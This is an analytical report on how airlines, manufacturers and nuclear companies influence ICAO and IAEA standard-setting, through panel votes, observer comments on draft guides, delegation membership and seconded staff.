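| | For the ban | Against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| State nominees | Brazil, China, Russia, Spain, United States | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |
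| Organisations' nominees | ICCAIA, IFALPA | IATA |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

The result would have been 10–5 against without the three organisations, whose votes narrowed the margin slightly but did not change the outcome. Aircraft manufacturers wanted the stricter rule, but airlines opposed it. Airlines earn money from carrying batteries, while manufacturers do not and would face scrutiny if one of their aircraft burned.

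Commercial considerations entered the panel's reasoning through the majority as a whole. *Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) quotes the panel's report, according to which most members thought that tighter packing limits and a lower state of charge would make the risk acceptable and avoid the "detrimental effect to worldwide demand and commerce" of a ban. Ten government nominees accepted that argument. Some of them may have first heard it from airlines or battery makers, but the list of votes doesn't show whether they did.

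IATA also argued on safety grounds. Its cargo chief, Glyn Hughes, told The Loadstar, a freight news site, that most incidents involved counterfeit, badly packed or undeclared batteries, and that a ban would stop only compliant shipments. In August 2015 a handler at Heathrow had noticed smoke coming from a shipment whose test report turned out to be counterfeit. The argument is partly convincing, although a complete ban might also have kept a few such parcels off aircraft.

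The battery makers had no vote on the panel, but according to The Loadstar, half of the submissions to it came from their industry. They first argued that a limit on charge was premature, then that it should be 55 per cent of capacity instead of the 30 per cent under discussion. Fire researchers from the US Federal Aviation Administration had found that at 30 per cent most of the cells they tested did not set off neighbouring cells. The panel chose 30 per cent, following the government agency's own test data over the industry's objections.

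Officials told the Associated Press that it would be unusual for ICAO not to follow the panel's recommendation. But in late January 2016 the Air Navigation Commission recommended the ban, and on 22 February, less than four months after the panel's vote, the Council adopted it as an interim measure, effective from 1 April. ICAO (2016) named the manufacturers' and pilots' associations as the ban's most vocal advocates. ICAO attributed the decision to fire tests and to information from its Flight Operations and Airworthiness Panels as well as the Dangerous Goods Panel. The Rechargeable Battery Association, an industry body, complained to Jackman's magazine of an "unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures".

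The case is good evidence that a panel's vote does not bind the bodies above it. It is weaker evidence that those bodies would overrule a panel in an ordinary case, because this proposal had the support of the United States, China, Russia, Boeing and Airbus, and most rejected proposals do not. The battery association's complaint and the officials' prediction also suggest that the Commission seldom overrules a panel. The normal timetable for changing an Annex did not apply, because the ban amended ICAO's Technical Instructions on dangerous goods, a detailed manual.

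Hughes objected to the publication of the votes, arguing that safety discussions belong "behind closed doors" because people who expect publicity may feel they have to vote a certain way. Secrecy does protect members who want to vote against their nominator's wishes, but it also prevents anyone outside ICAO from counting how often industry votes have decided a panel's recommendation.

### IATA's papers at the 2025 Assembly

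Industry can also influence which subjects ICAO works on. The Assembly sets the direction of ICAO's work for the next three years, and invited organisations may submit working papers to it. For the 42nd Assembly, in September and October 2025, ICAO accepted fourteen papers from IATA, which represents over 370 airlines with about 85 per cent of global air traffic. IATA (2025) described nine of the topics before the meeting. Afterwards Thomas Reynaert, IATA's senior vice president for external affairs, reported "very strong alignment" between its views and the outcome. The table compares IATA's requests with the results given in *A Reflection on the Outcomes of ICAO's 42nd Assembly* (Reynaert, 2025).

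| What IATA asked of states | Outcome in IATA's account |
|---|---|
| Keep CORSIA, the carbon offsetting scheme, as the only economic measure on aviation's emissions, and supply more credits | The Assembly endorsed CORSIA as the single global market-based measure and supported the call for credits |
| Go on taxing airlines' profits where the airline is based | It asked governments to protect ICAO's role and agreements on tax |
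| Bring passenger-rights laws into line with ICAO's principles | It asked governments to uphold the principles |
| Protect aviation's radio frequencies | It asked for safe separation from other users' frequencies |
| Finish accident reports on time | It asked governments to meet the existing requirement |
| Counter interference with satellite navigation | It asked governments to reduce the effects |
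| Offer incentives for sustainable aviation fuel and review the targets for its use | It supported a global accounting and reporting framework for the fuel |
| Set realistic dates for fitting new equipment to aircraft | None given |
| Raise the age limit for airline pilots from 65 to 67 | It supported collecting more data |

The outcome is close to what IATA requested on six of the nine topics. But on most of those, IATA was asking states to keep or carry out something they had already agreed, as its director general, Willie Walsh, pointed out before the meeting. For example, ICAO's accident investigation rules already require a final report within a year, but only 57 per cent of accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a public one. A reaffirmed policy scores zero on the preference-attainment measure because the Assembly has not moved towards IATA's position by urging members to follow existing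 rules.

The request to raise the pilot age limit would most clearly have changed a standard, but it did not succeed. Massy-Beresford, in *ICAO Rejects IATA-Backed Proposal To Increase Pilot Age Limit*, called the outcome a rejection, while IATA's account stressed the support for more data. Reynaert does not mention the request about equipment dates, in which airlines wanted ICAO to set more realistic deadlines and adjust them when supply chains fail. This would have saved airlines money and might have delayed safety benefits. A study of industry influence should follow this kind of proposal over the next three years, because its success would show in the dates of later standards rather than in an Assembly resolution.

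IATA also had a less visible success with two procedural proposals, one to share ICAO's safety audit data more widely for standard-setting and the other to make more use of industry expertise in security. Reynaert describes both as "well-received". If ICAO acts on them, industry will have more information and a larger role in drafting the next standards, whatever their subject.

The Assembly's records make IATA's papers look more ordinary. Its Technical Commission, an Assembly committee separate from the Air Navigation Commission, reviewed an IATA paper on SARPs under the same agenda item as a South African proposal for a new Annex on the design of flight procedures. It declined to create the Annex and referred the idea to the Council, subject to budget and priorities. It also agreed that expert groups should further study a group of papers on accident investigation. Such a referral can be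 the first step toward a standard, even if it looks like a polite refusal, and it may send an industry paper back to a panel on which IATA has a voting member.

Reynaert is the official whose work the assessment describes, and wrote it for the airlines that fund IATA, so it probably leans towards reporting success. The fourteen papers show that IATA had access and used it, but not that the outcome would have been different without them, since many governments also want timely accident reports and protected radio frequencies. Proposals that failed may be better evidence of influence. IATA also "clearly voiced concern" about papers it considered harmful to travellers, shippers or airlines, but Reynaert does not identify them. Tracing what happened to those papers, and which delegations repeated IATA's objections, would test its influence better than comparing its wishes with the final resolutions.

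IATA used the same access in November 2026 at ICAO's Air Transport Conference, which meets about once a decade to set priorities for the economic side of aviation. IATA's *ATConf/7* lists nine papers, two of them written jointly with ACI, and calls IATA the only airline organisation "permitted to submit papers and provide technical input". One paper proposes that ICAO write a toolkit of good regulatory practice for governments, including cost-benefit analysis and impact assessment. The toolkit would help conscientious regulators avoid bad rules, but airlines would be the main source of the cost figures used in the analyses.

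## Nuclear industry observers and the drafting of IAEA safety standards

Trade associations can nominate voting members to ICAO's panels, but only governments can nominate members to the five IAEA committees that review draft safety standards. Nuclear companies can still influence a standard because their experts can help write the first draft, and their associations can attend the committees as observers and comment.

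### Who sits on the committees

The IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees* sets the rules for the 2024–2026 term. Each member state may nominate one senior representative and an alternate to each committee. The Deputy Director General for nuclear safety and security appoints the nominees and chooses each chair from among them. Members are expected to consult within their countries, coordinate the input of "national stakeholders" and present a national view. ICAO, by contrast, asks its panel members to act as individual experts. An IAEA committee member can therefore argue for the national nuclear operator's position without breaking the rules, as long as it is also the country's position.

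Representatives may bring supporting experts, and the terms do not restrict whom those experts work for. The Agency decides case by case whether to invite international organisations and non-governmental bodies as observers, permanently or for a single meeting. Only the committees' members approve plans and drafts.

States and observer organisations normally pay their own costs. A state that does not want to send anyone can name a "corresponding member", who receives the papers and comments in writing but does not generally attend. As at ICAO, an industry association can therefore attend meetings that some governments follow only through the papers.

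### What the associations report

The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI) represents companies that move nuclear material. Its *About the IAEA* says that WNTI has been an observer at the Agency for over 20 years and takes part in all the work of the transport committee and its expert groups. In March 2025 WNTI sent its members a revised draft of the transport regulations, SSR-6, with the table of comments on it. It also told them that governments could comment on a draft licensing guide until 25 May 2025, which gave companies time to approach their own governments.

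The World Nuclear Association, the industry's general trade body, sent three people to the transport committee's meeting in June 2026. They were a member of its staff, an employee of the French nuclear fuel company Orano, and the chief operating officer of the transport firm ALARA Logistics (World Nuclear Association, 2026). The ALARA executive presented the industry's report, which covered liability, differences between national rules, and refusals by carriers and ports to handle radioactive cargo. The Association also proposed a new project on the outlook for nuclear transport. The committee already had refused shipments on its agenda, so regulators shared at least part of the industry's concern.

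The accounts from both associations are evidence that they had access, but neither identifies a sentence in a standard that changed because of their work. SSR-6 would be a good place to look for such a change, since national authorities and international transport organisations adopt it. Its revision had reached the Board of Governors approval stage by August 2025, according to *IAEA Safety Standards Series (NUSSC)* (2025), a status list kept by GRS, Germany's technical safety organisation.

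The European Nuclear Installations Safety Standards Initiative (ENISS) represents nuclear licence holders in 16 European countries. CORDEL (2022), a page from the World Nuclear Association's working group on reactor licensing, describes ENISS as the common channel between these companies and regulators, including the IAEA. ENISS and the working group have long used the comment process, and both commented on a draft about classifying reactor equipment after seeing an earlier version in February 2009.

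The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nuclear power stations, is an observer in a group less directly involved in drafting. The IAEA's *International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) Membership List* (2024) lists it as the only observer in the group, whose senior experts advise the Agency on safety but do not approve standards.

### Where an industry expert can write text

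The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) divides the process into fourteen steps. The table groups them by who drafts and who decides.

| Steps | Who writes | Who decides | Opening for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: plan | A technical officer on the IAEA's staff | An internal staff committee | None in the rules |
| 3–4: review of the plan | The technical officer revises | Safety standards committees, then the Commission on Safety Standards | Observers comment |
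| 5–6: first draft | The technical officer, with outside experts | An internal staff committee | Industry experts can write text |
| 7: first committee review | The technical officer revises | Safety standards committees | Observers comment |
| 8–9: consultation | Governments comment and the technical officer revises | No approval at this stage | Companies go through their governments, and observers may comment |
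| 10–11: second committee review | The technical officer revises | An internal staff committee, then the safety standards committees | Comments only on how staff handled governments' comments |
| 12–14: endorsement and publication | Editors | The Commission, and the Board for the upper two tiers | None in the rules |

Industry experts have the most direct control over wording at step 5. The technical officer proposes the outside experts, committee members may suggest names, and directors in the safety department approve them. The officer remains responsible for the text and can discard what an expert writes. But reviewers usually respond to what the draft contains, so the people who decide its structure and what to leave out have an advantage. Published standards list the contributors and their affiliations, so outsiders can count how many came from industry but can't tell from the list who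 wrote which paragraph.

At step 9, if a government's comment conflicts with an observer's, the government's takes precedence. This rule protects governments only when one of them has noticed the issue and disagrees. Following the process also takes a long time, because the minimum times for the first eleven steps add up to 23 months, even if drafting takes only two.

### DS537, a guide for unproven reactors

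Most of the Agency's guides for nuclear power plants assume a water-cooled reactor with a long operating record. Draft DS537 is meant to advise on how to show that a design is safe when it uses a new coolant, fuel or manufacturing method. Many of these designs are small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 megawatts and which companies hope to build in factories and install on site.

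The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), the plan for the guide, attributes the demand to governments. Representatives of the United States, Britain and Canada, all with programmes to develop such reactors, had told the Agency that the need was "very timely". The guide is mainly for regulators, but it is also meant to help developers finish their designs before applying for a licence.

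The Agency planned three one-week meetings of about five outside experts, each of whom would also work for a week before every meeting. The experts would spend about 30 weeks in total, compared with 20 for the two technical officers, so outsiders would do most of the work on the first draft. The plan doesn't name the experts or their employers, but some may come from developers, who know the unproven designs best.

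Most of the comments on the plan in IAEA (2022) came from regulators. ENISS asked how the guide would differ from another planned one and corrected a paragraph number, and staff acted on both points. Britain's regulator made the more basic objection that no single guide could cover every technical aspect of technologies that might not exist yet. It proposed that the guide explain how developers can demonstrate safety, and the Agency adopted nearly the same wording. Japan's regulator also wanted a clearer scope. In this early round, regulators changed the plan more than operators did.

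The draft then went through four committees and was sent to governments. The IAEA's *Explanatory Note* gave 1 August 2025 as the deadline for comments, although the plan had scheduled this round for the second half of 2024. Comments had to come through a foreign ministry, a mission in Vienna or a national atomic authority. In Germany, GRS's *NUSSC-specific drafts for comments* also offers the public a form for proposing changes, and GRS forwards the proposals to the responsible bodies.

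### Sixty-seven comments from the operators

The public record is fuller for DS539, a revision of the Agency's guide to licensing nuclear installations. IAEA (2024) collects the comments the committees received before the draft went to governments, with the staff's replies. ENISS made 67 comments, compared with 46 from Canada and 33 from Germany. Many were small corrections. The table gives some of the more substantial ones.

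| What ENISS asked for | What the staff did |
|---|---|
| Add ageing, safety culture, insurance and other topics to those that licence conditions should cover | Added them |
| Say that operators "shall", instead of "may", review safety analyses internally before submitting them | Changed "may" to "should" |
| Move a recommendation that regulators review radioactive waste plans when they license a design | Kept it, but proposed changing "should" to "may" |
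| Encourage early talks with regulators especially for first-of-a-kind reactors, without singling out SMRs | Agreed |
| Delete two paragraphs as too detailed for a licence | Refused |
| Cover the manufacture of reactor vessels before a buyer has signed a contract | Refused, because states had too little experience |
| Include building and fire rules in early talks with regulators | Refused, because those talks should concentrate on nuclear safety |

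The first two requests would give operators more to do. ENISS also wanted the guide to mention protection against natural hazards more severe than a plant's design assumes, citing the Fukushima accident. These comments could reflect a concern for safety, the advantage established operators may gain from a demanding and predictable process, or both.

The waste recommendation is the clearest example in the table of an industry comment leading to a weaker text. ENISS argued that the company applying for a design licence may not be the one that later runs the plant and decides what to do with its waste. Staff replied that regulators typically ask for waste plans at the design stage but national requirements differ. The sequence of comment, reason and new wording is good evidence of influence, although the change is small and ENISS's argument is reasonable.

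It is harder to tell how much industry influenced the wording on public participation. The draft said that early talks between a regulator and a reactor vendor, before any licence application, should give the public a chance to take part. ENISS wanted to delete this, arguing that participation could "backfire" on openness between vendors, applicants and regulators. Canada asked why the public should take part when no licensing decision would follow, and suggested providing information instead. The revised text said the process "could include options for early public information". Staff attributed the change to Canada's edits and other committee comments. ENISS got most of what it wanted, but the change might have happened anyway because Canada had asked for nearly the same thing.

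Governments sometimes asked for less than the Agency wanted. Belgium proposed deleting the recommendation that applicants show they have adequate money and staff, because a regulator could not verify this. Agency staff kept the recommendation but allowed applicants to show that they would have these resources when needed. After this round, the draft went to governments. IAEA (2025) collects the comments from bodies such as Pakistan's nuclear regulator and Germany's environment ministry.

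### A weaker formal position than at ICAO

Industry formally has less power over IAEA safety standards than over ICAO's. Industry associations have no vote on the IAEA's committees, so they cannot combine to block a draft, as industry nominees sometimes could on an ICAO panel. IAEA standards also have less legal force, so companies have less reason to contest them.

Industry's informal position may be just as strong. If one of the five outside experts on an IAEA draft comes from a company, industry helps write the text. IAEA staff choose these experts, so a few officials decide how open the drafting group is. At ICAO, by contrast, an association nominates its own panel member. The same company can also comment on the IAEA draft through ENISS and again through its government, which is expected to consult national stakeholders and combine their comments.

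Influence is easier to trace at the IAEA than at ICAO, because the IAEA's tables of comments and replies are public, at least on the GRS website, whereas ICAO's panel vote on lithium batteries came out only through the press. The tables start with comments on the plan for a standard, but they do not cover the consultants' meetings, where outside experts help write the first draft.

### The harmonisation initiative

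Companies have a larger role in the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative (NHSI), a newer programme outside the standards process. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, announced it in March 2022 to speed up the safe deployment of advanced reactors, especially SMRs. By June 2023 it had more than 200 contributors from 94 organisations in 30 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA sees progress made by SMR deployment initiative* (2023).

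The initiative has two tracks. In the Industry Track, vendors and operators work on common user requirements, engineering codes, computer code testing, and the infrastructure a country needs for an SMR. In the Regulatory Track, national regulators work on sharing information, reviewing designs jointly before licensing, and using one another's reviews. The IAEA has also set up an "interface mechanism" that lets each track take part in the other's work.

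The Industry Track's group on codes and standards had 44 participating organisations from 18 states, with the World Nuclear Association as a key partner. Fischer's slides, *IAEA NHSI Industry Track Topical Group 2*, list one technical document and five working papers, the latest from October 2025. These documents cover subjects including the use of ordinary industrial parts in safety systems and the inspection of components that take a long time to make. The Regulatory Track has produced methods for cooperating on reviews. *Standards for Success*, Fisher's article in the IAEA's magazine, describes a process that the track was also preparing in 2024 for several regulators to examine one design together.

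The case for harmonisation is strongest for components like pressure vessels. A customer must generally inspect a vessel at each stage of fabrication, with its regulator involved. If a factory makes identical vessels for several countries, each country may repeat the same checks. Recognising one another's inspections would save money without necessarily reducing safety, and a small regulator could draw on the work of a larger one. The Regulatory Track leaves licensing decisions with national authorities.

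The aim of selling more reactors could set the priorities of the Agency's safety work. Grossi told the 2023 meeting that harmonised regulation "helps to lower the cost" of SMRs and makes trade in them easier. Aline des Cloizeaux, who chaired the Industry Track, was also the Agency's director of nuclear power. The Agency may legitimately pursue such aims, since its statute gives it the task of spreading nuclear energy, but regulators who join a programme with a deployment goal may find it harder to conclude that a design should be delayed. Common requirements can also end up only as strict as those of the least demanding participant.

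None of the initiative's products is a safety standard, so it could influence the standards only indirectly. The treatment of components ordered early could show whether it does. In 2024 staff declined ENISS's request to cover the manufacture of these components in DS539, because states had too little experience with it. The Regulatory and Industry Tracks then planned a joint technical document on the subject, due in early 2027. If the next revision of the licensing guide cites that document as evidence of the experience that was lacking, a subject that operators raised will have entered the standards through the initiative. This would be a problem only if regulators had accepted industry's solution without checking it.

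The industry also has an observer in the SMR Regulators' Forum, where regulators discuss these reactors. The IAEA's *List of Members* (2025) for the Forum names twelve states and three observers, two of them intergovernmental. The third is CORDEL, the World Nuclear Association's licensing group. The Agency had cited feedback from the Forum as one of its reasons for DS537. That does not show that CORDEL helped to prompt the guide, but observers can learn early which subjects regulators consider unsettled.

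### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

Governments can also weaken a safety rule when no firm takes part in the negotiations. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed in 2013 to amend Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the design and construction of nuclear power plants. The amendment would have required plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the plant. It would also have required countries to apply these objectives when choosing safety improvements for existing plants.

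The treaty's parties could not agree on the proposal in April 2014, but enough voted to send it to a diplomatic conference. Adopting an amendment there required consensus or a vote of two thirds of all parties, and three quarters would then have had to ratify it before it took effect. The United States was the most prominent opponent, and Russia also objected. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the treaty.

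On 9 February 2015 the conference instead unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It keeps much of the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

The cost of the Swiss text would have fallen mainly on operators of old reactors, and the United States had about a hundred reactors, most of them designed decades earlier. But the US government also had its own reasons to object. Its nuclear regulator must generally show that a new requirement for an existing plant brings a substantial safety benefit that justifies the cost, unless the requirement is needed for adequate protection. An open-ended treaty duty to improve old plants would have fit awkwardly with that rule. In Russia, the state owns the operator. Lobbying may have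 reinforced either government's position, but the outcome can be explained without it.

Governments with old reactor fleets did not always object. France had 58 reactors, and in July 2014 the European Union, of which it was a member, adopted a binding directive that set a similar objective for new plants and required reasonably practicable improvements to existing ones. Governments with comparable commercial interests accepted different obligations, which suggests that national law and politics mattered as well as the interests of operators.

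The Declaration's softer wording later came up in the drafting of DS539. The draft advised regulators to confirm that an operating plant "adheres to current safety standards". Brazil, citing the Vienna Declaration, wanted to add "as reasonably achievable". Agency staff declined, saying that nuclear installations should adhere to the current standards.

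## Industry employees in national delegations and on secretariat staff

Some company employees work on the governments' side of standard-setting. This bears on the second premise of the argument for non-commercial standards, that the people who speak for governments are independent of the firms. An airline manager may belong to a country's delegation and state its position. A company engineer may advise a delegation, but can affect the country's position only by persuading the officials who speak for it. A specialist may also join the staff of ICAO or the IAEA for a few years while someone else pays the salary, and may handle drafts meant for every country.

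### Delegates and advisers

Each government picks its own delegates to ICAO, but the Chicago Convention bars a state's representative on the Council from being actively associated with an international air service or having a financial interest in one. The ban does not cover ties to aircraft manufacturers or fuel companies, and it does not apply to delegates to the Assembly.

ICAO's *List of Delegates* (2022), for that year's Assembly, includes several people from the aviation industry. A senior manager at Emirates was a delegate of the United Arab Emirates, and two managers of the Cameroon Airlines Corporation were delegates of Cameroon. South Africa's delegates included the chief executive of the Airlines Association of Southern Africa. The list does not show what any of them did. The Emirates manager was one of about fifty people in a delegation that may well have had to follow instructions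 from a minister or regulator.

Delegation lists often give a delegate's job title but not the employer. The same Emirates manager appears in ICAO's published list for the 2025 Assembly with the same title but no airline. Other Emirati delegates that year included a "managing director and group CEO" and a "chief commercial officer", also listed without a company.

In the American delegations of 2022 and 2025, by contrast, almost everyone with a title held a government post, and even the advisers were mostly foreign affairs specialists, analysts and security staff. American companies still attend ICAO meetings, but their employees usually come with a trade association. People from Boeing, ExxonMobil and Chevron attended an environmental meeting this way in February 2025, according to *Industry has executed a ‘corporate capture’ of UN aviation body*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner.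 The number of company staff in state delegations therefore reflects national habits as well as influence. A government that owns its airline has an obvious reason to bring the airline's managers, while other governments can meet such people when they attend as observers.

The Chicago Convention also lets Assembly delegates bring technical advisers, who may take part in meetings but not vote. Canada's 2022 delegation included a president and chief executive and a vice president for technology, both apparently as advisers. Their titles fit Nav Canada, the private non-profit company that runs the country's air traffic control. Members of the IAEA's safety standards committees may also bring experts, regardless of who employs them.

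With an industry adviser, the second premise still formally holds, because an official decides what the country says. But an official who reads out a company's brief without being able to judge it is hardly more independent than a company delegate would be, even though the attendance list would make the delegation look more independent.

### InfluenceMap's counts

The most detailed figures come from InfluenceMap, the think tank that has accused ICAO of capture. It studied the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), which develops ICAO's rules on aircraft noise, emissions and carbon offsetting. CAEP had 25 member states in 2019 and holds a full meeting every three years.

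ICAO does not publish the employers of CAEP delegates, so InfluenceMap compared attendance lists with what it could find online. According to Eco-Business' *Global sustainable jet travel talks too opaque, exposed to corporate tinkering*, InfluenceMap's 2022 study found that corporate representatives made up 31 per cent of attendees at ICAO's climate meetings since 2016. Over 20 people who represented states also worked for aviation or fossil fuel firms. For its 2025 study, InfluenceMap also searched LinkedIn and found industry employees in CAEP's working groups.

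According to InfluenceMap's *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude* (2025), industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 7 to 1 at the 2019 meeting, 10 to 1 in 2022 and 14 to 1 in 2025. The table gives the numbers behind the 2022 and 2025 ratios. The 2022 numbers come from another Guardian article, which e-mc2.gr reposted as *Revealed*. The 2025 total and the 2022 association figure are calculated from the published numbers.

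| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All delegates | 439 | about 234 |
| Delegates of industry associations | about 109 | 72 |
| Delegates of environmental groups | 11 | 5 |
| Company employees in state delegations | at least 16 | 8 |
| Industry share, counting both routes | 29% | 34% |
| Association delegates per environmental delegate | 10 | 14 |

The rising ratio of industry to environmental delegates is misleading. Industry associations sent about a third fewer people in 2025 than in 2022, while environmental groups sent fewer than half as many as they had in 2022. Two more environmental delegates would have kept the ratio at about 10 to 1. Industry's share of all attendees also rose, because total attendance fell faster than industry's. That finding is more reliable because it does not depend on whether a few campaigners could travel.

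The ratios also leave out the company employees in state delegations. Counting the eight of them as industry would raise the 2025 ratio to 16 to 1. But they were only about 6 per cent of the roughly 133 people representing states, and InfluenceMap had found at least twice as many in 2022. The 2022 group came from Saudi Aramco, the Emirati oil company Adnoc, Etihad, Emirates and Japan Airlines, among others. Most of these firms are state-owned, so their employees were representing the government that owned their company.

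### What a headcount can show

The counts are good evidence of industry presence. They are probably too low for state delegations, because some people have no online profile or leave out their employer. Overcounting is also possible, since a profile may still list an airline job that its owner has left for a ministry.

Large observer delegations are much weaker evidence of influence. The manufacturers' association had a delegation of 41 in 2025, but observers do not vote on what CAEP recommends. Having more people does help an association follow the working groups that prepare the analysis the committee relies on. CAEP had eleven of these groups before the 2025 meeting. An association with dozens of specialists can follow all of them, while a coalition that brings five people to the main meeting probably cannot. InfluenceMap found three Saudi Aramco employees and one from Adnoc in the group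 on fuels, and people from United Airlines, IATA and the airports' association in others. ICAO does not publish the groups' membership, so it is unclear whether states or associations nominated them.

According to InfluenceMap figures reported by Eco-Business, corporate representatives made up 31 per cent of those at ICAO's climate meetings, 25 per cent at the equivalent meetings of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, and 1 per cent at the UN climate talks. The low share at the climate talks is unsurprising, because they cover the whole economy and attract enormous numbers of people. The IMO is the fairer comparison, and its share is six percentage points below ICAO's.

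A headcount also records only the job that someone held at the time, so it misses moves between government and industry. An official of the US Federal Aviation Administration was in the American delegation to the 2022 CAEP meeting, whose report named him as vice-chair for the next meeting. He has since become a vice-president of Airlines for America, the US airlines' trade body. This does not suggest that he favoured airlines while in government, but anyone worried about independence would want to know about such moves.

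Governments with enough specialists of their own need company staff less. European states pool their specialists in a working group that prepares for CAEP. *Progress and priorities in focus at EAEG-CAEP working group meeting* (2026), from the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), describes an April 2026 meeting where the experts studied noise standards for helicopters and light propeller aircraft and heard reports from ICAO's technical groups. A state outside such a group may have nobody to send to CAEP except an airline's environmental manager.

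### Secrecy at CAEP and ICAO's reply

To find out whether company employees in state delegations took their employers' side, a researcher would need to know what each delegation proposed. CAEP's rules make this very difficult. The fullest description is in ICSA's *Public participation and access to information at the International Civil Aviation Organisation* (2019). ICSA, the International Coalition for Sustainable Aviation, is the only environmental group that may attend CAEP, and it wants wider access, so its complaints are not neutral. Its account of the rules is specific, however:

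- The Council's general rules make committee meetings open by default, but CAEP and its subgroups meet in private.
- The Council approved a set of directives for CAEP and has not published them.
- Observers in the technical working groups sign non-disclosure agreements that expose them to unlimited financial liability.
- ICAO does not publish draft standards or governments' comments on them.

ICAO had reviewed CAEP's procedures by 2019 and agreed to share more information with states that are not CAEP members, though not with the public. InfluenceMap found the non-disclosure agreements and the ban on journalists still in force in 2025. ICAO published the report of CAEP's February 2025 meeting in September, 11 days before the Assembly opened. The report listed attendees without their companies and did not identify who made which contribution. Members did propose an ad hoc group to discuss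 CAEP's governance.

ICAO has answered these criticisms twice. In 2022 its spokesperson told Eco-Business (*UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*) that only countries take decisions, while observers, including environmental ones, supply technical expertise. Governments do not tell ICAO whether their representatives also work for firms. The spokesperson said non-disclosure agreements are "not unusual" in standard-setting, so that participants can discuss privileged technical information freely. ICAO also complained that InfluenceMap had not contacted it before publishing. In 2025 ICAO again defended confidentiality, citing commercially sensitive data, and added that the Council and Assembly review CAEP's results in broadcast sessions.

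Saying that only countries decide does not answer the criticism about delegates, which is about who speaks for those countries. ICAO says it isn't told who employs delegates. This helps its critics more than its defenders, because ICAO could not have checked whether delegates worked for industry. A one-line declaration of employer on the registration form would provide most of the missing information without revealing any engineering data.

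The argument that secrecy protects technical data is stronger. An engine manufacturer might refuse to share test results if its competitors could read them in a public report, and CAEP would then write its standards with worse information. That justifies protecting the results, but not keeping the membership of working groups or a government's policy position secret. A delegate told the Guardian that some aircraft data may be sensitive, but rejected secrecy as "a general rule that governs everything". The IMO's environment committee lets those who make submissions choose whether to publish them. In 2022 the US delegation also asked for greater openness at CAEP, so the demand does not come only from campaigners.

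The Council broadcasts help less than they seem to, because they begin after CAEP has settled the technical content. If a delegation weakened a draft in a working group, viewers would see only the weakened text.

### Staff on loan to ICAO

ICAO's Secretariat includes secondees, whose salaries come from outside the organisation. The Council's policy on them (ICAO, 2022) took effect on 25 May 2022. ICAO may accept secondees when it lacks a specialised skill, needs urgent help with a new task or cannot fund part of its programme. It normally announces each opening to all member states and on its public website. The Secretary General makes the final choice, and the first term lasts up to three years.

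The policy has four main safeguards:

- Secondees should not have responsibility for financial or policy decisions, although they may supervise operational work.
- They do not represent their sponsor, and they may not seek or accept instructions from it or from anyone else outside ICAO.
- They sign a conflict-of-interest declaration and must tell their supervisor at once about any actual, potential or perceived conflict, which ICAO must resolve in its own favour.
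- They cannot take a paid job at ICAO during the secondment or for six months afterwards.

The last rule prevents secondees from using the loan as a shortcut to a permanent post at ICAO. It does not stop an engineer from returning to a manufacturer the day after the secondment ends, with fresh knowledge of draft standards that the manufacturer will have to follow. A safeguard against industry influence would need a waiting period before such a return, or at least a ban on working on subjects that affect the former employer.

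The ban on policy decisions also leaves secondees plenty of room for influence. An ICAO job description for three secondees in aircraft operations includes reviewing draft proposals from panel working groups, coordinating with panel members, and reporting the panels' work to the Air Navigation Commission. Secondees in these jobs can affect which problems the Commission hears about and how clearly those problems are explained. A supervisor who knows the subject could catch a slanted report, but ICAO often uses secondees because it has too few people with that knowledge.

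### Whether a company could sponsor a secondee

The 2022 policy allows three kinds of sponsor: states, international organisations outside the UN's common employment system, and "educational, scientific, research, or other" institutions. It does not explicitly include or exclude companies. A lawyer would probably read "other" to mean institutions similar to those listed, such as universities or research institutes. ICAO's page on secondment opportunities supports this narrower reading because it refers to "governments and other official bodies", which excludes airlines and manufacturers unless they are state-owned.

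Two indirect routes look more plausible. An international trade association could argue that it is an international organisation, because ICAO already invites several such associations to its meetings under that description. A government could also sponsor someone from its national airline, because the policy does not require a secondee to have worked for the state. In either case, the secondee would still have to sign the declaration and refuse instructions.

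ICAO's written agreements with sponsors would show whether it has ever accepted such a secondee. ICAO posts them on the Council's website, which the policy treats as separate from ICAO's public website. Publishing each secondee's sponsor and previous employer would take very little work.

This matters in practice because ICAO is seeking many secondees. Its page has more than 70 entries for Montréal alone, some for several posts and some apparently repeated. They include officers for CORSIA, carbon markets and sustainable aviation fuel, subjects in which airlines and fuel companies have a large financial interest. ICAO wants many of the posts filled "as soon as possible", which suggests that it struggles to find sponsors and so has a reason to be less selective about them.

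The documented example of recruitment is less worrying. In 2019 Brazil's civil aviation regulator, ANAC, advertised a two-year ICAO post through a public notice. ANAC (2019) states that the secondee would be under the Secretary General's sole authority and that all ties with the releasing government or agency would be suspended. Someone who expects to return to the agency will still care about its managers' opinion, but the agency here is a regulator rather than a company.

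### The IAEA's cost-free experts

The IAEA has a similar arrangement with a franker name. IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019), a leaflet for member states, describes people with skills that the Agency lacks or cannot afford under its regular budget. There are three types:

| Type | Who pays | Status | Longest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The donor state gives the IAEA the full cost, and the IAEA pays the expert | Staff member under the Director General | Seven years, including other IAEA service |
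| B | The donor state pays the expert directly | Contractor under a special service agreement | Three years |
| C | The IAEA and the donor share the cost, for developing countries without a convertible currency | Contractor under a special service agreement | Three years |

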